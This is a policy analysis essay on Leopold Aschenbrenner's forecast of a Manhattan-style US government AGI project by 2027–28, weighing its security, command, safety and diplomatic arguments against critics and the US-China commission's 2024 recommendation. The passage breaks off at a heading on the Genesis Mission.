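# Aschenbrenner's forecast of a US government AGI project by 2027–28

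## What Aschenbrenner predicted and how he expected it to happen

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German AI researcher and investor who worked in 2023 and 2024 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He belonged to its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak of information, which he disputes. On June 4, 2024, he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays in five chapters (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). In it he argues that AI will reach human level within a few years and pass it soon afterwards. Along the way, he wrote in a passage that The Free Press later quoted, "national security forces not seen in half a century will be unleashed." In the fourth chapter, *IV. The Project*, he describes what those forces will do. He predicts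 that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have "some form of government AGI project", which he calls The Project.

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence: AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a sceptical review of the series, puts it in terms of jobs, as AI that can do and automate complex knowledge work at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than any human. Aschenbrenner expects the first to lead quickly to the second through an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI of every kind, which is a far wider sense than his.)

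He models The Project on the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. He ends the chapter with a photograph of Robert Oppenheimer and Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, and the line "See you in the desert, friends", which refers to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is predicting what Washington will do, whether or not the result is good. But much of the chapter argues that the government *ought* to take charge, above all because no private company could keep its work safe from Chinese spies. Those arguments support the prediction only if officials come to share them, and Aschenbrenner says he is sure that they will. His forecast therefore depends on guesses about both technology and how people in government think.

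Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in part of his forecast. He announced the series in *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* with an investor's complaint that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, covers both The Project and the AGI investment firm he was then starting. Goldman (2026), in a profile for Fortune, describes the firm's hedge fund as the essay turned into an investment thesis. The fund gains when AI companies and their suppliers grow as fast as he said they would, so his views on the pace of progress call for some caution, but the fund gives him no obvious reason to want the government to take over.

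### From better models to a government project

Aschenbrenner writes that in 2023 AGI went from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings and summits of world leaders. He thinks a couple more years of such change would make a government takeover of AGI development a normal thing to discuss in Washington, and he expects advances in AI to cause that change.

Aschenbrenner expected "the next truly shocking step-changes" in 2025 or 2026. AI would bring the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year in revenue and beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. Some companies would be worth $10 trillion, and he expected the market mania to make people take AI seriously, much as the stock-market crash of early 2020 made them take Covid seriously. If that was not enough, by 2027 or 2028 companies would have trained models on clusters of chips costing over $100 billion, and AI agents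 would begin to take over software engineering and other office work.

Aschenbrenner expects the "first genuinely terrifying demonstrations of AI" during this period. His examples are a model that helps novices make bioweapons and a model that hacks critical systems on its own, though he allows for "something else entirely". He also considers the discovery that China has infiltrated the leading American labs "fairly likely to be a major factor in the ultimate trigger". Spies would want a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that China will also have a formidable AGI effort of its own by then.

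Next, a consensus forms among leading scientists, company executives and officials that AGI is close and that superintelligence will follow. All the later steps depend on this one. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns "somber", and people in the Pentagon and in closed congressional briefings start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, then decide that it does. By "late 26/27/28" the effort is under way. The leading labs merge, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location while a trillion-dollar cluster goes up at record speed. The intelligence explosion is running by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030.

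Aschenbrenner attaches no probabilities to his forecast and admits that his account is "extremely abbreviated". It seems weakest in the step from consensus to a government project. Frightened officials could instead leave the labs in private hands and require tests, restrict what companies release, or impose security rules. He considers regulation and dismisses it as too slow for an intelligence explosion. He may be right, but officials could still choose it, since governments under pressure often adopt policies that do not work.

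### Covid and the uranium committee

Aschenbrenner relies mainly on two historical cases to make a sudden takeover seem plausible. The first is his memory of late February to mid-March 2020. He could see that Covid cases were growing exponentially and that hospitals were heading for collapse, while the mayor of New York was still dismissing the fears and urging residents to keep going to the theatre. Aschenbrenner felt he could do nothing except stock up on masks and bet on a fall in share prices. Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP. He calls the response "late, crude, blunt", but his point is that the government did eventually act on an enormous scale.

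The Covid response shows that Congress can spend trillions of dollars quickly despite gridlock. But most of that money was relief for households and businesses, which is different from taking control of a technology that private companies already own and sell. An AI emergency may also be harder to recognise than Covid was. Full hospital wards were clear evidence of a crisis, but experts can argue for a long time about what a model's test results mean.

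The atomic bomb is the closer parallel, and Aschenbrenner emphasizes how slowly the government acted on it. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb might be possible and begged his colleagues to keep their results secret, but they mocked or ignored him. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. The government responded by forming an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which achieved little. Enrico Fermi, whose chain-reaction experiments were central to finding out whether a bomb was possible, received just $6,000 (about $135,000 today) after months of waiting. Szilard believed that the government's slowness delayed the project by at least a year. According to Aschenbrenner, the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began in December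 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter.

He concludes from this that a government can look hopeless for years and then act suddenly once most of the relevant scientists agree. He expects the same with AI, with Washington "incredibly late and hamfisted". But he leaves out that Japan also attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and the United States entered the war. Scientific consensus mattered, but the government was about to mobilize its whole economy anyway. The history of the bomb therefore doesn't support Aschenbrenner's claim that The Project will happen even without a major war.

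The precedent also means that slow government action cannot count against the forecast before its deadline. If fumbling comes before a crash programme, then a weak committee or a small grant in 2025 or 2026 fits Aschenbrenner's forecast as well as it fits the view that no project is coming.

### What would count as The Project

Aschenbrenner leaves the project's form open. The strongest version is nationalization, with the state owning the labs and their researchers working for the military. He says it need not come to that, "though it might!" He expects "a more suave orchestration". The labs, the major cloud-computing companies and the government might set up a joint venture through defence contracts or something similar. The labs might agree to merge into it more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), as they had agreed to safety commitments with the White House in 2023. Or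 the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which are private companies that have shareholders and build weapons to order.

Readers have interpreted Aschenbrenner's forecast differently. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads the chapter as a call for "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history". That is too strong as a description of ownership. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner calls his main scenario "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since private firms make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Dubach is closer to right about control. Whatever the project's legal form, Aschenbrenner expects it to be "functionally a project of the national security state", meaning the defence department, the intelligence agencies, and the White House and congressional bodies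 that direct them.

This breadth makes the forecast hard to refute. If a defence contract is enough, almost any large Pentagon purchase of AI could count as The Project, which would make the forecast nearly trivial. Requiring nationalization would let critics declare it false on terms Aschenbrenner never accepted. His Boeing example suggests a fairer test. Boeing can sell airliners to any buyer, but stealth fighters only to the government. By that standard, a lab that sells the Pentagon access to its models but decides for itself what to train, and for whom, is only a supplier. It would be part of The Project if the government directed the development of its most capable systems and controlled who could have them, regardless of who owned the lab.

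Defenders of the forecast also can't easily argue that The Project exists in secret. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He thinks the country should not repeat this, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. A classified start is possible, but an effort with trillions of dollars from Congress would be hard to hide.

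Aschenbrenner also hedges the date. After naming 2027 or 2028, he writes that an "important free variable is not if but when", and that the government may not realise what is happening until the intelligence explosion has already begun. He is therefore making two predictions. The first is that the US government will take charge of superintelligence if it is close, and the second is that this will happen by 2027 or 2028. If 2028 ended with no project, the second would have failed, but a defender could keep the first by arguing that AI had not advanced enough to make the government act. That defence is weaker than it looked in 2024, because AI has advanced roughly on his schedule. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker profile by Stephen Witt that lists predictions from the essay that have come true, including spending on AI infrastructure to rival the US defence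 budget and AI that outperforms PhDs at intellectual tasks.

### The November 2026 letter

Aschenbrenner has since brought his technical dates forward. In a letter to investors dated November 24, 2026, he expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028*. The letter also reports that his fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese-language account, gives more of his reasoning. He estimates that algorithms already improve two to three times as fast as before because AI helps with the research, and that AI as a whole improves 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He expects 2027 to bring roughly three years of progress at the 2024 pace, within a range of two to six. He thinks automated systems could replace human AI researchers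 on a large scale by the end of that year. He concedes that a shortage of chips slows progress by limiting experiments, which only double in number while AI can write fifty times as much code.

The predictions that 晓静 relays cover technology, company revenue and asset prices, but not a government project. Still, the new dates make the sequence Aschenbrenner laid out in 2024 harder to sustain. He wanted the government to have a couple of years to secure the labs and build a working organization before the intelligence explosion. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, a project that starts that year would not have that time. It would begin during the explosion or after it, and he had warned that such a late start would be "far more chaotic".

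His portfolio may be a clue to the form he expects The Project to take, if he still expects it at all. The fund's largest private investment is Anthropic, one of the companies any such effort would have to include, and he thinks it could be among the world's most profitable companies by the end of 2027. That is hard to reconcile with nationalization in the same period, but it is compatible with the Boeing arrangement, under which shareholders keep their shares.

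### Eight parts to check

Aschenbrenner does not rank the parts of his forecast, but his wording suggests that government control is the core. He grants that there is "a lot of flux within the exact mechanics" but insists that "one way or another, the USG will be at the helm". The consensus is also essential, because without it nothing in his chain of events would bring the government in. The rest is mostly detail, even where he states it flatly. For instance, he says early in the chapter that the allied coalition will happen, but later treats it as another free variable. In the later passage, he compares it to the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb, and names Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries as likely members.

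| Part | What he predicted | Essential or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Warning event | A frightening AI demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese infiltration of the labs | Detail; a likely trigger of no fixed kind |
| Expert and official consensus | Scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close | Essential |
| Merger of the leading labs | Labs join a national effort more or less "voluntarily" | Detail |
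| Trillions from Congress | Appropriations for chips and power | Detail |
| Secure site | A few hundred core researchers move to a secure location | Detail, though he states it flatly |
| Government in the chain of command | The US government directs the work, whoever owns the labs | Essential |
| Allied coalition | Democracies join under American leadership | Detail |
| Date | Under way between late 2026 and the end of 2028 | Essential to the dated forecast; a free variable in the conditional one |

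## Why he thought government must take charge, and the objections

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on officials deciding that they cannot leave superintelligence to private companies. In *Situational Awareness* he gives four main reasons for that decision: companies cannot keep their models from Chinese spies, no chief executive should command a decisive weapon, competing labs will neglect safety, and only a government can handle the international crisis he expects to follow. But officials could accept all four and still leave the companies separate and in charge of their own research.

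Aschenbrenner's reasons share the premise that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war. He also thinks the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Analysts at CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argue that a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power by finding valuable tasks it does more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this might not always work. Aschenbrenner could reply that a superintelligence would work out how to do this itself. That may be true for hacking, but new weapons also need factories, which would be hard to build in a few months.

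### Security

Aschenbrenner writes that in some sense "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". He expects China's Ministry of State Security to make stealing model weights its first priority, and he thinks a private company probably could not prevent the theft. The security measures he has in mind include extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a sealed facility for classified material), limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for the data centres.

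*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) supports his premise in detail. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Staff at one lab joked that they worked for the leading Chinese AI lab, since China was probably spying on everything they did. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders understood the problem and did not care, because the government would at most punish them lightly for bad security, while slowing down to fix it might lose them the race.

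Much of this evidence is anonymous, and Harris and Harris blacked out parts of the report, so outsiders cannot check how they inferred near-certain penetration from poor security. But Aschenbrenner's argument depends only on the weaker claim that a determined state could get in, which is easy to believe.

It is harder to believe that a government project would keep spies out. Harris and Harris point out that American data centres rely on Chinese-made components, many of which an adversary could use for surveillance or sabotage. Taiwan makes and packages most of the chips, and moving this production to the United States would take years. A large fraction of the labs' researchers are Chinese nationals, whom a national project would have to exclude or watch closely. Washington would inherit all of these problems. Even the original Manhattan Project had a spy, Klaus Fuchs, who passed bomb secrets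 to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos.

The state could also supply much of the security without taking control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US military, that companies may be unable to keep model weights from well-resourced states without government assistance. The intelligence agencies could help by warning labs about spies, vetting their staff and testing their defences, and Congress could make strict security a legal duty. Harris and Harris themselves list steps the country could take immediately without a full national project.

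Aschenbrenner's best reply is that security this strict amounts to control. A lab is no longer an ordinary company if officials decide who may work there, watch employees all day and restrict when they can quit. But the lab could still choose which models to train and whom to sell them to, and the government would have to take over those decisions for The Project to exist. The security argument therefore supports compulsory protection for every frontier lab. It gives much less support to merging them, since a merger would leave fewer sites to guard but would also put everything worth stealing in one place.

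### Who gives the orders

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and thinks the head of a private lab might be able to "literally coup the US government". He adds in a footnote that the chief executive would not need the employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He sees government control as the conservative alternative to the radical proposal of leaving such power in private hands.

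But an obedient superintelligence would let a president seize power without much human cooperation, just as it would a chief executive. Aschenbrenner trusts the state because laws, courts and customs, such as generals refusing illegal orders, have restrained it for hundreds of years. The labs' own governance structures, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". (He seems to mean OpenAI's nonprofit board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.) Yet the restraints on the state have worked partly because anyone who wanted to seize power had to persuade thousands of soldiers and officials, who could refuse.

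*Liberty by Design* warns that better laws alone could not control an executive branch that had superintelligence. It proposes that Congress and the courts use AI themselves so that their oversight can keep pace. Harris and Harris share this worry and want safeguards like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked.

The nuclear chain of command is an odd model for that purpose. It is part of the only chain of command that Aschenbrenner says has proven itself, yet it depends heavily on one person's judgement. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have introduced legislation to limit that authority for a first strike, polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with it, and some other nuclear-armed countries require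 more than one person to decide.

Aschenbrenner's safeguards are Senate confirmation of key officials and the "helpful checks and balances" he expects from allied countries. Confirmation is a weak safeguard, because senators vote once and the president can usually dismiss the official afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a stronger one, in which Congress gives a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of what AI systems may do. A president could still defy the board, but would have to do so openly.

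Some critics would rather keep several independent labs as a counterweight to the government. Aschenbrenner answers that the country does not restrain its nuclear forces by giving private companies arsenals of their own. That is a good answer if the labs would have to fight the government, but a rival developer with comparable models would also be well placed to notice misuse and expose it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their co-authors go much further in this direction. They distrust a private race as much as Aschenbrenner does, having earlier predicted that it would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. But they would delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, rather than concentrate the technology in a government project.

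His case against private command is convincing, and it justifies public control over any military use of superintelligence. But it does not show that the government should direct the research. The danger of a coup is a reason against putting all the leading researchers and models into one organization that answers to the president.

### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner doesn't trust competing companies to slow down when they should. He expects at least some labs to neglect safety even if most are careful, and competition could push all of them to race through the intelligence explosion. A merged project could "spend some of our lead" over China by pausing to solve safety problems. He imagines officials who see ambiguous warning signs in their latest AI and have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months.

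In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs that would lead the United States to race for superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know it, then a country that is losing the race has a strong motive to attack the leader. Both sides also have a motive to skimp on safety, which makes them more likely to lose control of what they build. And if the United States wins, its government will hold a power that could overwhelm democracy at home.

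Aschenbrenner's example supports his critics' point better than his own. In it, officials are considering a delay when intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A national project under that pressure may be no more willing to stop than a company is. It is also unclear how much of a lead the country would have to give up. Harris and Harris write that until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose", since China may be able to copy each advance. The safety argument therefore works only if the project has already solved the security problem.

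He can fairly answer that critics should compare The Project with the likely alternative, a race against China and another among American companies. A merger would end the race among the companies. He admits he isn't confident that the government would be competent, but he describes relying on startups as much closer to "praying for the best". His reply is strong unless the merger makes the race with China worse, which it might if Beijing took an American crash programme as proof that it needed one too.

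Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralized AGI project less dangerous if it happens, without taking a side on whether centralization is likely or desirable. After interviewing experts in AI safety and governance, she proposes seven features, including a team to work on verifying international agreements, another to track adversaries' progress, an audit system, and limits on how far AI may automate the project's own research. The two most relevant to Aschenbrenner's dilemma are reporting rules and pause protocols.

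Under her reporting rules, technical staff would tell the leadership about dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. For emergencies she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would need a positive case for safety before each new stage. It should also keep the option of abandoning the race if the evidence suggested that it could not build AGI safely.

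That last recommendation may be the hardest to follow, because an agency meant to beat China would have to conclude that it should stop trying, based on evidence its own experts would probably dispute. Setting the thresholds in advance would help, because officials would not have to argue about them during a crisis.

Congress could impose most of these features on private labs too. A merger would add the ability to stop all the work with one decision, leaving no domestic competitor to exploit the pause. Safety therefore seems to come closest, of Aschenbrenner's four reasons, to supporting a single project. But a law that let the government halt frontier training at every lab at once would achieve much the same thing. Aschenbrenner's objection that regulation is too slow is weaker here, because officials could use an emergency power Congress had already granted as quickly as a project director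 could order a halt.

### Rivals and the nonproliferation deal

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get so far ahead that it can set terms for everyone else. The Project would bring together the best Western scientists and every available chip. Washington would then offer other countries, including dictatorships, a bargain modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses, and the United States would enforce these restrictions if necessary. In return, they would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not use superintelligence to attack them.

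Rivals may attack the project before the offer is made. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, the others have reason to sabotage it by hacking the project or striking its data centres. They would fear both that the project would succeed and that its makers would lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a RAND newsletter, adds that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

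The promise at the centre of the bargain is also hard to believe, because no other country could make the United States keep its word once it alone had superintelligence. A rival that foresaw this would do better to act while it still could. Washington might avoid the problem by making the offer before its lead was decisive, but it would then have less to bargain with.

Aschenbrenner expects attacks, and he lists defending the data centres among the reasons for government involvement. He could also say that China would have just as much reason to sabotage a private lab on the verge of superintelligence. That is right, so the threat of sabotage counts against any race for dominance, whoever owns the labs. But a government project would probably be more provocative, because a company can plausibly say it is building products for customers, while the government would have no such innocent explanation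 for a secret site run by the Pentagon.

A government takeover might also fail to increase the American lead, and The Project could even lose it. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal wants the government to build strong relationships with the labs, but he warns that politicizing those relationships or overstepping their limits would slow innovation and erode international trust in American technology.

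RAND researchers have proposed that the government avoid committing itself. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes their "Freedom of Action" strategy. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in what Washington does with the labs.) RAND compares seven possible strategies, among them a global moratorium, joint development with China, and "Dominance", in which the United States leads and suppresses everyone else. Aschenbrenner's plan is close to Dominance, although his offer to share the benefits makes it gentler. The best choice depends on five things that nobody knows yet:

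- how close AI is to being too dangerous to develop
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether it can suppress other countries' programmes

Aschenbrenner's plan needs favourable answers to at least three of these questions: coexistence has to be possible, the lead has to be decisive, and suppression has to work on any country that refuses the bargain. RAND recommends that the government also prepare for other answers by tracking AI development and computing power at home and abroad, developing ways to verify agreements, and writing emergency plans. A separate RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), likewise puts avoiding disaster and preserving long-term options ahead of winning. *Equilibrium Strategies on the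 Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race and finds that adding shared dangers to the model, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

Aschenbrenner would point out that keeping options open is risky, because a secure data centre takes years to build and a government that waits for certainty may find it can no longer start a project in time. But this is a reason to build secure sites now, which RAND's approach allows, and the government can do that without merging the labs. The international argument does support deep involvement by Washington, since only governments can sign treaties or deter attacks by other states, but it gives little reason to think Washington should run the research.

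### How much the atomic bomb explains

Gibbons accepts the nuclear comparison as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility, but thinks it misleads about how AI does harm. A president's launch order could kill vast numbers of people within half an hour, whereas the harm from a publicly released AI model comes later, as malicious users apply it to cyberattacks or biological weapons. Nuclear strategy has no equivalent to such a release. The decision to release a model therefore matters at least as much as who commands the most powerful one, and a government could control releases through testing and licences without directing research. Aschenbrenner also expects developers to publish the weights of models that lag the best ones by a couple of years. If he is right, The Project would only delay the spread of many dangerous capabilities.

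The historian Adam Tooze objects to the Manhattan Project comparison on economic grounds. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, an Arabic translation of his Financial Times column, Tooze (2026) calls the Manhattan Project a model of state-led industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of the private business of search engines and advertising. The technology companies first paid for it with their own cash and then turned to Wall Street. Its leading figures are businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest, and when they warn about existential risk, people suspect them of wanting regulations that would protect their market position.

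Stopping AI might crash the stock market, which stopping the Manhattan Project would not have done, as Tooze notes in *Against historic normalization* (2026). This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's safety argument in particular, because his project director, unlike General Groves, would have to weigh a three-month pause against its effect on share prices and company debts.

The wartime race for the atomic bomb also provides weak support for racing. The United States built the bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one first. But an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his experts estimated that a bomb would take three or four years. China is a more credible competitor in AI, and Harris and Harris call its labs "genuine contenders". Even so, China may not be pursuing superintelligence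 in particular, and American officials could misjudge its intentions as badly as they misjudged Germany's.

Aschenbrenner's less famous precedent, Boeing's wartime work, is stronger. Boeing developed the B-29 bomber with the military, at a higher cost than the Manhattan Project. It then built the B-47 and B-52 and used what it had learned in the 707, the airliner that opened the jet age. Private profit and state control of the most dangerous weapons coexisted for half a century, and Tooze himself supplies some support for this comparison. He cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1990s dollars) on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, and notes that much of it went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed.

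That history makes the contractor version of The Project believable. But the Pentagon could tell Boeing what kind of bomber to build because nobody else was buying bombers. The AI labs have plenty of other customers, so the government would need a legal way to override the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials. By reserving the necessary computing power for its own project, the government might in effect ban frontier training anywhere else without nationalizing any company. She cautions that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

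## The 2024 commission proposal and the 2025 Genesis Mission

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his forecast, an official advisory commission asked Congress for a programme to build AGI that closely resembled The Project. The commission had no power to start one itself. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national AI programme that he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its goal was not to build AGI.

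### The commission's request

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) has 12 members and can only advise. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress created it around the time of the debate over China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to keep watch on both China and the executive branch. It usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes a report with recommendations.

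On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first description matches how most people use the term, but the second is closer to superintelligence. To fund a crash programme, Congress would have to know which of the two it was paying for and when the work was finished.

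The commission proposed two measures. The first would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Because Congress funds most federal activity one year at a time, a company would hesitate to build a huge data centre for a government customer that might lose its funding the next year.

The second was a "DX" rating for the things AI developers need. The Defense Priorities and Allocations System lets the government attach a rating to an order, which the supplier must then fill ahead of ordinary commercial orders. DX is the higher of the two ratings. If Nvidia's chips or a manufacturer's gas turbines were sold out for two years, an AGI project with a DX rating would go to the front of the queue. The rating only determines who gets deliveries first. Congress would still have to appropriate the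 money, though MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the rating as giving AI programmes top funding.

The commission did not decide who would direct the research. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme were also contracts with industry. Much of the money did go to industry, and companies such as DuPont built and ran the bomb plants. But General Groves commanded the Manhattan Project, and the companies worked to his orders. A contract with an AI lab could give the government the same authority or only access to a model.

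### Was China racing?

The commission gave little evidence for its sense of urgency. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Yet the full report, at nearly 800 pages, mentions AGI only where it recommends an American programme, and it does not identify a Chinese programme. In its best-known statement of its ambitions, a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, China set targets for the size of its AI industry. A secret Chinese AGI effort is possible, but the commission did not show that one existed.

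Kuiken argued that the country should not wait for proof. He told Axios that when he proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, he urged them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. He had a recent example in DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that had just startled Washington with a model close to the leading American ones. But this argument would support a race whatever the evidence. An official in Beijing could make the same argument, and could now cite an American commission's unanimous call for a race.

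Axios also asked about the danger that humans might lose control of AGI. Kuiken said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. His answer did not address whether either government could control it. Randall Schriver, another commissioner at the time, was not troubled by the administration's dislike of regulation and worried more about Americans being "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

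Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the case for a national AGI effort but think the commission chose the wrong model. (Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer.) The Manhattan Project had to produce a single weapon, but they expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology that will most benefit the country that spreads it through its economy. They think secrecy would hinder that spread, and that a secret military programme would make the public distrust AI, just as they believe the association with nuclear weapons made people distrust nuclear power. Such a programme could also start a contest in building power plants and data centres, which China is very good at.

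They prefer Apollo, which was public and civilian-led. Their version would pay for AI education, applications in health care and government, research on designs that companies neglect, safety work, a national store of data and a large expansion of electricity supply. It would also include diplomacy to keep the rivalry with China from escalating.

Their point about secrecy is persuasive if AGI turns out to be useful mainly in the way electricity is. It is weaker if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could decide a war, because they reject that premise and don't plan for it. Apollo is also an odd name for such a broad programme, since NASA had one goal and a deadline, and everyone could see whether it had succeeded. Kuiken might not object to the change of model, because he treats both programmes as examples of the same kind of contracting.

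### Two years without a programme

There is no public sign that Congress acted on the recommendation. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, legislators were busy with a budget bill. By the autumn of 2026, the main argument in Washington was whether to slow down frontier AI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Republican senators blocking attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, so Congress was not passing restraints either.

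The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) makes nine of its key recommendations public, and none of them proposes an AGI programme. A tenth, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is classified, so outsiders cannot rule out that it does. On AI, the commissioners asked for tracking technology in advanced chips and for a rule that would let Chinese customers rent the most powerful chips through the cloud but not buy them. They used the language of a national race only for quantum computing, where they wanted a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. They presumed that China was racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and was probably hiding its best work, much as Kuiken had reasoned about AGI.

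The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission picks new themes each year, and none of its six hearings in 2025 was mainly about AI. That could explain the change in 2025, but not in 2026, when its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) had a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commissioners now want independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) before Americans use them for sensitive purposes. They also propose a national data initiative and want exporters of advanced chips to certify that sales to China will not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The article describes no proposal for an AGI programme.

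Kuiken, who had brought the AGI idea to the commission and is now its vice chair, also has a new priority, a national data strategy. In August 2026 he called it the commission's most important recommendation, according to Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from March, gives the reasoning. China's factories produce data that nobody can scrape from the internet, and open models need less computing power to deploy, so China could gain an advantage in industrial AI even if American chip controls succeed.

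The commission's record fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's expectation that better AI would lead officials in Washington to call for a Manhattan Project. The commission called for one in 2024, well ahead of his schedule, then turned to data and supply chains while the models improved enormously. It is only one advisory body, and its membership has partly changed. But if rising capabilities were pushing officials towards a government AGI project, a commission that had already endorsed one should have been among the most likely to keep supporting it.

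### The Genesis Mission

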